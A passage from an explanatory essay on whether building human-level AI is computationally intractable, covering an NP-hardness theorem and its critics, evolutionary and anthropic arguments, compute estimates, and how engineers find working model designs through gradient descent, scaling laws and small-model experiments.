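Such a proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The theorem does not let D be completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to draw examples from it in polynomial time. That restriction makes sense if human thought is computation, but it excludes very little, since a computer can also produce random gibberish in polynomial time. A defender of the theorem could try to show that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary in some relevant sense. Guerzhoy says such a result would be highly interesting, but nobody has produced one.

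One could also try to prove intractability by finding a part of human behaviour that is worth learning but that no machine can learn. Encryption is a possible example. People can follow instructions for encrypting a message, but someone who sees only the messages and their encrypted versions may have no feasible way to work out the rule. However, people usually do such calculations on paper, and the rule may be much easier to learn if the examples include the intermediate steps. If the encryption uses a secret random key, nobody without the key could predict the result, so a machine's failure to do so would be uninteresting.

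Finally, every real learning method has an inductive bias, and one of these may suit human behaviour even though a blind search would take impractically long. Nobody has proved that we can't find the right bias, though we may never find it.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. That last point is the most defensible part of their paper. A company that guarantees success needs a reason to believe that its method will work, not just that human-like programs are possible in principle.

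Van Rooij and Guest, two of the original six authors, repeated the claim in 2026. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, they present the theorem as settled and write that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. They do not mention Guerzhoy or answer his objection. In a footnote to the preprint, they concede that AI systems may predict how people perform on "well-circumscribed tasks", but maintain that these systems cannot do so across all domains.

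That concession is hard to reconcile with the proof. Perfect-vs-Chance is about as narrow as a task can be, with only two possible behaviours, 0 and 1, and it is still NP-hard. So the theorem gives no reason to think narrow tasks are easier to learn than general ones. To explain why machines have learned so many narrow tasks, van Rooij and Guest would have to appeal to the structure of those tasks. They would then also have to show that human behaviour as a whole lacks any structure a machine could use.

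### Testing the claim on real models

The theorem sets such a low standard that it is easy to check whether a program can meet it on human text. Here the situation is everything a writer has written so far, the behaviour is the next word, and only the word the writer actually chose counts as correct. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a random guess is right 0.01% of the time. Roughly one word in twenty of ordinary English is "the", so a program that always answers "the" is right about 5% of the time, or 500 times as often as chance. Its accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the preceding text, and language models are far more accurate.

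The claim that existing systems miss the theorem's low bar is therefore false for written English. Clearing the bar doesn't show that they write like humans, since the program that only outputs "the" clears it too. The low bar makes the theorem impressive for arbitrary data, but it also makes clearing the bar weak evidence of human likeness.

In response to evidence of this kind, Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the problem may be solvable in practice for very simple situations, but they expect performance to break down as situations approach the complexity of real life. It is reasonable to look for such a breakdown, but they do not say how large n must be before it occurs, and this cannot be derived from an NP-hardness result. They also suggest that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough, which makes it difficult to say what evidence could count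 against their view.

Other sceptics have made predictions that were easier to check. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that GPT-2, an early language model, could not complete "Three plus five equals", and that probably no model trained only on text could. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) points out that GPT-3 could do such sums in 2020.

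Models have since handled much more complex situations. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs. But the article also raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the difficulty of a task for a model depends on more than the complexity of the situation, and a single measure such as n leaves out most of what determines it.

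Behaving like a human is also different from being as capable as one. In the formula, Bₛ contains only things that humans might do, so a Go program that found brilliant moves no human would consider would count as a failure. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or human-level" cognition as though one result covered both, but most definitions of AGI are about what a system can do. Careful tests do find differences between models and people. For example, models more readily judge a news source on thin evidence. Such differences are good evidence against treating a model as a stand-in for a human mind in psychology, which is a large part of what van Rooij and colleagues care about, but much weaker evidence that a machine can't do the same work.

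### What remains open

Guerzhoy sorts the arguments against language models into five types, according to what each one says is impossible:

1. No computer can produce human-level language at all. Some sceptics infer this from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.
2. A computer could produce it, but only with an intractable amount of work. He reads Fodor's argument about relevance as a tentative claim of this type.
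3. A tractable program exists, but a language model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data.
4. Language models cannot represent such a program, however long they train. This is true of some simpler systems, such as those that choose each word by looking only at the last few.
5. Human language is not a computational process, so asking whether a model can produce it is a mistake from the start.

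The Ingenia theorem is an attempt to prove the third type of claim. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of other arguments are also claims of this type. Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that language models lack an internal model of how the world works. A large enough neural network can represent a very wide range of programs, probably including such a model, so the question is whether training on text will produce one.

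Nobody has proved whether human-level ability can be learned with practical amounts of data and computation. The answer depends on facts about human behaviour and about particular learning methods, so it will probably come from building and testing systems. Models have already learned a good deal that sceptics expected to be out of reach, which is evidence against intractability but doesn't disprove it.

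Any argument from NP-hardness also depends on the unproved assumption that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find (P ≠ NP). If P = NP, the NP-hard problem behind the Ingenia theorem would be tractable. The theorem needs the slightly stronger assumption that even methods that make random choices cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

P versus NP was still unsolved at the end of November 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard NP-hard logic problem takes exponential time. He raised it to 96% after both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and he thinks a proof of P ≠ NP could follow at any time.

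The work on VP ≠ VNP also shows that an intractable problem need not take an astronomical number of operations. Anthropic showed that a certain calculation on an n-by-n table of numbers needs at least about e^((ln n)^(4/3)) operations. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, but when n is 1,000 it is only about half a million, ignoring constant factors, which is less than n². The best known method takes around 2ⁿ operations, but the proof doesn't show that this many are necessary. Likewise, a proof that learning human behaviour is intractable would not show that it must take an astronomical amount of time.

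Even a proof that P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances already deliver most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, without breaking encryption.

A proof of P ≠ NP would strengthen the Ingenia theorem, but it would not answer the objection about distributions. Sceptics would also still have to account for Guerzhoy's point that a physical process has already produced creatures with human-level language, and that unless this happened by extraordinary luck, the process cannot have been intractable.

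## Did evolution find intelligence by luck, or by a search too large to repeat?

Natural selection produced the human brain without any plan or understanding, and optimists have long concluded that engineers can do something similar. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally in 2010 that since evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary physical means, people can probably produce it too before long.

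Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem can't be very hard, so clever people will solve it by some method. In the second, engineers run an artificial version of evolution on fast computers and get the same result. Both versions assume that intelligence had a reasonable chance of evolving, and a sceptic can reply that we were lucky. The second also assumes that engineers can get enough computing power to repeat the search, and a sceptic can reply that the search was too large.

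If neither reply works, evolution puts an upper limit on how hard building general intelligence is. People can use theory and plan ahead, while natural selection can only act on random changes. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation.

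### The case for luck

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who now leads research at the AI alignment group CORAL, argued that evolution found intelligence by luck in *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a mid-2010s post on the forum LessWrong. She treated designing an AGI as a search for the program that scores highest on some measure of intelligence, and conjectured that the work grows exponentially with the program's length. She supported this with two analogies. The first was to methods that solve every problem, which tend to be mathematically impossible, because an AGI's owner could give it any other problem to solve. The second was to Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of finding patterns that tries every program that could have produced the data. Even if each program may run for only T steps, the search takes around T × 2^T steps.

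But evolution has limited resources too. Kosoy explained its success by arguing that it almost always fails to produce intelligence, but that in an infinite universe even an extremely unlikely event happens somewhere. Our view is biased by an observation selection effect, because only the places where evolution succeeded contain anyone to wonder about it.

A rough calculation shows how much luck Kosoy's hypothesis might require. Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, estimated very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. If each had been an independent random guess, 10^40 guesses would have been about enough to find one particular 66-letter sequence of DNA, while the human genome has about three billion letters. Baum concluded that evolution cannot have worked by brute force, so most of the genome must have accumulated through small changes that were useful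 at the time. Kosoy's hypothesis requires only that one component could not have arisen this way. Suppose that component needed 1,660 exact letters to appear at once, slightly more than an average gene uses to specify its protein. The odds against a single guess would be about 10^1000 to 1, and after 10^40 guesses the odds against success would still be about 10^960 to 1.

Kosoy herself noticed a problem with the timing. A step that depends on extraordinary luck should take a very long time, even once everything it builds on is in place, yet humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor only about six million years ago. She therefore divided intelligence into an easy module, E, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard module, H, which it can't. In her account, our ancestors first had an early version of E and a crude substitute for H that worked in a narrow range of situations.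 Then H appeared by luck, and natural selection quickly adapted E to it. It would count against this account if some part of E had evolved shortly before H. The best candidate she could think of was hands, which she dated to 100 million years ago, and she thought that was early enough to be consistent with her account.

If she is right, engineers have no hope of finding another H. They would have to copy the one in the human brain, by emulation or reverse engineering, and could at most write a better E.

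### Replies to Kosoy

One commenter on the post pointed out that a problem can be exponentially hard in general and still be feasible at the size that matters. Kosoy agreed that this could be true of human-level AI. Others objected that engineers don't need the best possible program, and that simple rules of thumb often find good solutions to NP-hard problems. That is true of many NP-hard problems, but for some, even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard.

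Another objection is that high complexity doesn't necessarily make something hard to produce. Kosoy guessed that any AGI has a high Levin-Kolmogorov complexity, which is the lowest possible sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time, among programs that print the AGI's code. A commenter on an early version of this argument replied that random sequences have the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity (the same measure without the running time) and are trivial to produce. Similarly, no short program could print an exact photograph of a gravel path, but anyone with a camera can take one, because the information comes from the path. The weights of a trained neural network would also be hopeless to guess, but they depend on data that engineers can collect. So high complexity would be an obstacle only if there were no data from which a machine could learn the hard part.

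One commenter argued that if H separates humans from chimpanzees, engineers should find chimpanzee skills easy and human ones hard. The opposite seemed to be true, because computers played chess brilliantly but could not find their way around a jungle. Kosoy replied that chess was too narrow to count and that AI failed at tasks that require creativity, "like proving mathematical theorems or formulating theories of physics". Understanding AI has since reported that an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and ITHome has reported that an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Neither model copies the brain. So either creative mathematics, which was Kosoy's own example, doesn't need H, or engineers have found a replacement for it.

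She could answer that these systems learned some of what H does from text that people wrote. That may well be true, but it would mean that a machine can learn the hard part from text, which is very different from having to scan a brain.

### P equals NP, or a very unlikely event

Guerzhoy uses the same problem to argue against sceptics who think that producing human-level minds is intractable. He argues that because evolution succeeded, they must accept either that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth or that P = NP and the problem was tractable. Some computer scientists doubt that P ≠ NP, though this view is unpopular, and he thinks it is clearly more reasonable than believing in such an unlikely event.

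The choice is less clear than Guerzhoy suggests. If the universe is large enough, an event that is extremely unlikely on any one planet will still happen on some planet, and all observers will live on planets where it happened. Guerzhoy mentions this possibility but does not examine it. A sceptic can also reject both options, because evolution may have been able to solve an intractable problem at the size of a human mind. This reply is consistent with the problem being intractable, but it means that intractability is no longer a reason to think engineers will fail.

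### Two ways to reason about being here

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether any evidence could distinguish luck from an easy search. Intelligence might be "non-hard" and evolve on most planets with life, or "hard" and evolve on only one in 10^1000. Either way, every civilisation will find that its own ancestors evolved intelligence.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason about observers, and this affects what we should infer from our existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading rules with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this setup and find that you are in room 7.

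Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the observers in some group, such as all the people in the rooms. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, you had a 1% chance. Once you see that you are in one of those ten rooms, heads is therefore a hundred times as likely as tails.

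The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see the number. Seeing the number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, which makes them even.

If we apply only the first rule and compare ourselves with other evolved, intelligent beings, the evolution of intelligence on Earth is no evidence that it evolves easily. Sonar's presence here, however, is evidence that sonar evolves easily, as Shulman points out, because intelligent observers could live on a planet without bats or dolphins. Suppose sonar evolves either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis against the first by 100.

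Adding the second rule makes the luck hypothesis extremely improbable. Easy evolution would produce about 10^1000 times as many observers like us, so we should favour it by that factor. Even if all other evidence favoured luck by a trillion trillion to one, the odds against luck would still be 10^976 to 1. However, the rule does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable, because we appeared late in Earth's history and see no aliens.

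This is a suspiciously large conclusion to draw from the fact that we exist. The same rule makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as we start by giving that idea any chance at all. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will find this objectionable, and then ask what we can conclude from the evidence without the second rule. Kosoy disliked both approaches. She later called her own treatment "unforgivably oversimplified", but expected that a better one would still favour copying the brain.

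### Octopuses, crows and locks

Selection effects guarantee only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, not that it also evolved in octopuses or crows. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Learning, memory and tool use therefore probably didn't need extraordinary luck once nervous systems existed.

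Shulman and Bostrom point out limits to this argument. A crow's brain may work in a way that can't develop into anything like a human one, much as an old chess program could not develop into a general thinker. All these animals also inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and evolving those cells may have been the lucky step. Similarly, eyes evolved in many separate lines, but all of them use opsins, proteins already present in the common ancestor. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of luck than it seems, because the first species to get there may take the place that another would have filled, and humans have outlasted all their closest relatives.

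The timing of evolution provides a separate test. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but we consider only the people who open all five in time. For them, the three hardest locks each take about the same time, roughly 0.2 to 0.3 hours, because anyone who needed longer on one of them ran out of time. This would be true even if one of the locks normally took a million years. The time left over at the end is also similar to the time spent on each hard lock.

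In evolution, a hard step is one that would normally take longer than the period in which the Earth can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, with about 1.1 billion years left. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it appears at least this early is 0.8^n. That is 80% with one hard step, 21% with seven, 1% with twenty and about one in five billion with a hundred. Shulman puts the likely number between zero and seven.

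The test limits the number of lucky steps but not how improbable each one was. A single step with odds of 10^1000 to 1 would leave the same traces as one with odds of a thousand to 1. The test does make it unlikely that two hard steps happened recently. If six earlier steps happened at random times over 4.5 billion years, the chance that any of them happened in the last six million is less than 1%. But the final step can come just before observers appear, as it does in Kosoy's hypothesis. Her hypothesis is therefore compatible with the count of hard steps, although the animal evidence means that H must be something crows, octopuses and chimpanzees lack.

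Nor does the timing favour the opposite extreme. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Shulman is left with three main possibilities:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, at least once there are simple nervous systems.
- There was one hard step between clever animals and humans.
- The nervous system of the worm-like ancestor happened to be unusually easy to extend, and that was the lucky part.

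The results of AI research are better evidence on this question than fossils because no selection effect distorts them. People would be here to observe the results whether attempts to build AI failed or succeeded. If only an extremely lucky design could do more than a crow, engineers working with crude artificial neurons should have got stuck at about that level. Instead, their systems write software and prove theorems. This makes a hard step between animals and humans much less likely, at least for those abilities. It is weaker evidence against the idea that nervous systems evolved by luck, because engineers borrowed the artificial neuron from biology.

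### The price of running evolution again

Even if evolution needed no special luck, it may have needed more trials than any computer could repeat. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation required by counting neurons, since an engineer who wants to breed intelligence has to run each candidate brain to see how well it performs. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, a generous assumption of 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Adding a factor of ten for all other animals gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so the simulation must cover a billion years. Shulman and Bostrom want it to finish in one year, so it has to run a billion times faster than life.

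The remaining input is the number of operations per second needed to simulate one neuron, which depends on how much detail matters. The totals in the last column include the conversion from years to seconds, at 3 × 10^7 seconds per year.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
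| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Separate simulation of each neuron's many parts | 12 billion | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. Their least demanding model needs 1 FLOPS per neuron, so simulating 10^25 neurons at 10^9 times real speed would take 10^34 FLOPS.

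The slip affects one of their conclusions. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and they estimated that computers became ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would become about 10^15 times as powerful in a century, and the fastest would run at about 10^31 FLOPS. That is almost exactly their printed lower figure, yet they wrote that a century would not be enough. Their conclusion is right with the corrected figure, which is a thousand times more than computers would reach in a century.

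An engineer could search for intelligence with much less waste than natural selection. Much of natural selection goes into things like the arms race between parasites and immune systems, mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring, and intelligence is often selected against because big brains need food and take time to mature. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and see no good way to choose between these numbers. But their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, and if intelligence also needed luck, an engineer might have to simulate a great many planets.

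Ajeya Cotra used a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. One of her reference points, the "evolution anchor", was the total computation done by all nervous systems from the first neurons to humans. She put it at about 10^41 FLOP, close to the row of the table with the least computation. She treated this as a very cautious estimate and gave more weight to lower ones.

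The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021. He argued that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much engineers will need from how much evolution needed. An upper limit may be correct and still be useless for prediction, because the amount actually required depends on methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Fifteen orders of magnitude

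Later developments support Yudkowsky on this point. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many of them far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That is at least fifteen orders of magnitude below Cotra's evolution anchor of about 10^41 FLOP.

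A model trained with more computation isn't even reliably better than one trained with less. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computation than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4.5 was better than OpenAI's o3 at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on an index of general capability and GPT-4.5 only 137. The difference came largely from a later stage of training, in which models practise solving problems.

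The figure of 10^26 covers only the training of a finished model. Developers also run experiments and train models they never release. Even if all this took a thousand times as much computation as the final model, the total would still be twelve orders of magnitude below the anchor. Engineers didn't need to repeat evolution's search to produce the abilities these models have. For abilities the models still lack, such as forming lasting memories as people do, the gap doesn't directly show that engineers can avoid repeating the search, but they could use far more computation and still stay below the anchor.

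A sceptic can object that the comparison is unfair because evolution started with no examples of intelligent behaviour, while Claude learned from an enormous number of them. One way to allow for this is to add the computation behind all the human thinking that produced those examples. Roughly 10^11 people have ever lived. If each lived for about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, with a brain that did the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, all human thought so far comes to about 10^35 FLOP. That is a billion times the computation used to train Claude, but only a millionth of the evolution anchor.

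The sceptic can also count the computation needed to evolve the people who did the thinking. The advantage then disappears, since human writing would not exist without human evolution. So the gap doesn't show that a machine could reach human-level intelligence from nothing with 10^26 operations. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but nobody has done the same for general intelligence.

Engineers don't have to start from nothing, though, because they can use the results of evolution's search, which are available in what people have written as well as in brains. The objection that the search is too large to repeat was about how much computation engineers would need, and they have used far less than evolution's search would require. Faster chips can't explain the difference, because an operation counts the same on a slow chip as on a fast one. It must come from the data and from a much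 better search method than random mutation.

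## How do engineers find a working design without trying them all?

Engineers can easily do better than random mutation, but they still face an enormous search. To build a language model, they have to choose an architecture (the arrangement of units and connections), the training data, a training method and dozens of numerical settings. Even twenty choices with five options each allow about 10^14 designs. If a full-size test takes 28 hours on a hundred thousand chips, testing every design in turn would take about 300 billion years. Each test also includes a second search, in which training has to find good values for billions of weights.

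A developer can afford perhaps a handful of full-size tests a year, so a sceptic can fairly ask why any of them should succeed.

### Following the slope

The search for weights looks the harder of the two. If each of N weights could take only two values, there would be 2^N settings, or about 10^301 for a network with 1,000 weights.

Engineers avoid trying every design by letting a neural network's weights vary smoothly. A slight change in a weight then produces a slight change in the error. The ratio of the change in error to the change in weight is a slope, which shows which way to move the weight. Gradient descent uses the slopes of all the weights at once. The computer runs the network on some examples and measures the error. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule to calculate the slope for each weight. It moves every weight a small step in the direction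 that reduces the error, then repeats the process with new examples.

This is practical because getting every slope takes only about three times as much computation as running the network, however many weights it has. Running the network takes roughly 2 FLOP per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards takes about 4 more. An engineer who nudged the weights one at a time and reran the network after each nudge would need a billion runs for a billion weights.

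Developers use the same 6 FLOP per weight and token to calculate the total compute for training, C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Training a network with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 33 hours on one chip running at 10^15 FLOPS.

Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best weights. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that deciding whether any weights fit a set of examples perfectly is NP-hard, even for a network of three units. Gradient descent can also get stuck in a dip, where every small change to the weights increases the error. Critics expected this to happen, but in practice it has mattered less as networks have grown, because a dip can trap the method only if it slopes upwards in every one of billions of directions. Large networks also have many good sets of weights, and an engineer needs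 to find only one. Two training runs that start from different random weights usually end with different weights and nearly the same error.

Most design choices, however, have no slope to follow. A network can have 24 layers or 25, but not a number in between, and there is no smooth path from one collection of web pages to another. Engineers have to run experiments to make these choices.

### Learning from small models

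They run most of them on small models, which cost thousands of times less to train. This helps only if the small models predict how large ones will turn out. Often they do, because the error of a well-designed model falls along a smooth curve as the training computation grows. This regularity is a scaling law, and one common form of it is

L(C) = E + a / C^b

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and C is the training computation. E is the error that would remain with any amount of computation, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers find a, b and E by fitting the curve to small training runs.

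Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for small versions of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They used a floor of 1.9 and found an exponent b of 0.093, so ten times as much computation removes about 19% of the error above the floor. At 10^15 FLOP the error was about 5.3. The rest of the table follows from the law, and the last column converts each error into the probability the model typically gives the correct token (e^−L).

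| Training computation | Error above the floor | Total error | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 3.40 | 5.30 | 0.5% |
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.74 | 4.64 | 1.0% |
| 10^17 FLOP | 2.22 | 4.12 | 1.6% |
| 10^21 FLOP (extrapolated) | 0.94 | 2.84 | 5.8% |

The three small runs together would use about a nine-thousandth as much computation as the large one. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI similarly predicted the model's final error accurately from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

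Extrapolating this far magnifies small mistakes. Another team with a similar method found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. With 0.106, the predicted error at 10^21 FLOP is 2.69 instead of 2.84. A model on the original curve would need about seven times as much computation to reach 2.69. The error in predicting text also doesn't fully measure how useful a model is, as the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 showed.

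Small trials have also misled the field. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, used scaling laws to decide how to divide a training budget, and advised spending most of any increase on larger models rather than more data. Two years later a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and demonstrated it with a model called Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of the Kaplan team's models, weights the team had left out of the count, and a training setting it had kept fixed. The field still produced good models during the two years it followed the earlier rule, but they were more expensive to train than necessary. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the corrected rule reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7.

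Some settings don't carry over from small models to large ones unless engineers take precautions. The usual example is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. A unit in a wider network adds up more inputs, so its output changes more when every incoming weight moves by the same amount. A learning rate that works for a narrow network can therefore make training unstable in a wide one.

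Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI developed a method called muP (short for "maximal update parametrization"). It rescales each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that a training step changes the layer's outputs by about the same amount at any width. With the most common training algorithm, the learning rate of the inner layers must be inversely proportional to the width. If 0.01 works best in a network 256 units wide, one 8,192 units wide needs 0.01/32, or about 0.0003. Engineers can therefore tune a small network and calculate the settings for a large one. In 2022 the team tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The large model beat OpenAI's published scores for that size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training it once.

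Cruder versions of the idea also work. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) needed learning rates for models of many sizes. They searched for the best rate at only five combinations of model size and data, fitted a formula to the results, and used it for most of the other runs. In spot checks at one larger budget, the calculated rates were at or near the best.

### Many designs work about equally well

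Trials that need little compute would not be enough if good designs were rare and isolated. Researchers tested whether they are, partly by accident, when they tried to automate the choice of architecture.

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one neural network to design others. It tried 12,800 architectures for classifying small pictures, using 800 graphics chips for weeks, and the best was about as good as the best that people had designed. Many groups then built more efficient search methods. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared some of these methods with random search, which picked architectures at random from the same set of options and dropped unpromising ones early. Random search did at least as well as a leading method. The same year a team at Facebook generated image-recognition networks by connecting their parts at random, under a few general rules. These networks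 matched or beat standard designs that needed similar amounts of computation, and their accuracies differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

These results were disappointing for advocates of architecture search, but they make combinatorial explosion less worrying, because engineers don't need to find the best design if a random one is nearly as good.

Language models show the same pattern. In Kaplan's 2020 experiments, a wide network with 6 layers and a narrower one with 48 layers and a similar number of weights had errors within 3% of each other. Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a modern Transformer, one at a time, with older versions. Most swaps changed the computation needed to reach a given error by less than a factor of two.

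The search is also shorter if engineers can judge one choice without redoing all the others. Patel and Han combined seven model recipes from different years with seven collections of training data and trained all 49 pairs. Adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in test scores, and part of the remainder was noise. When effects add up like this, 13 runs are enough to estimate the scores of all 49 pairs, and twenty choices with five options each would need 81 tests instead of about 10^14.

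Real design choices are not that independent. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from separate changes. Multiplying those gains gives an improvement of 21.7 times over a pre-Transformer design, but the combined changes delivered 7.9 times. An engineer who tested each change separately would have been right to adopt them, but would have greatly overestimated their combined effect.

The flatness of the design space only partly answers the sceptic. Architecture searches chose from parts that people already knew worked, so their results show that designs similar to a good one also tend to work, but not how anyone found a good one in the first place.

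### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave one explanation in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that for seventy years AI researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first and then held progress back. Search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, eventually worked better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

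If he is right, engineers can ignore most of the design space, because training can settle how a mind should represent objects, space and other people. They still have to find a learning method that keeps improving as computation gets cheaper, but there are far fewer such methods to consider than possible minds.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People had given image-recognition networks an inductive bias suited to photographs, labelled the photographs, and designed a suitable architecture for each new kind of problem. Sutton has since questioned whether language models are a good example of his lesson, because they depend heavily on what people have written.

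Patel and Han's experiment gives Brooks some support. Between 2019 and 2025, better public training data made small models 12.0 times as efficient with computation, while better model recipes made them only 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the data work was selection, which sounds like the handcraft Sutton warned against, but part of it is now learned too, because the best recent collections use a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han also think their figures understate the benefit of better recipes, which mainly kept very large training runs from breaking down, and they suspect that careful selection matters less for large models.

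The essay is more useful for describing which ideas last than for finding them. Someone still had to invent the Transformer, and computation alone would not have produced it. Whether engineers can keep having such ideas is a separate concern.

### Does discovery slow down?

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves thought engineers could not find a working design without trying them all, or at least not fast enough for machines to overtake human intelligence by 2045, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they called their main objection the "complexity brake". The better scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs also arrive irregularly, and nobody can schedule them.

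Ayesha and Parag Khanna, discussing Allen's article in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, highlighted its comparison with birds. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also needs to know how the parts work together. Most of the article is about understanding the brain, but AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* points out that Allen also applied his "complexity brake" to building intelligence from scratch. AI Impacts found the argument impossible to assess as it stood, because knowing that progress towards a distant goal is slow is little help in predicting the arrival date without some measure of both speed and distance.

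In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen that software, like hardware, improves quickly. He cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design can't be endlessly complex, because it has to fit in the genome. He put the part of the genome relevant to the brain at about 25 million bytes after compression, less than many ordinary programs.

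The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a short design can still be very hard to find. There are 2^200,000,000 possible designs of 25 million bytes. The first argument uses the right kind of evidence, but only a single example from a different field. Researchers have since collected the measurements that AI Impacts wanted.

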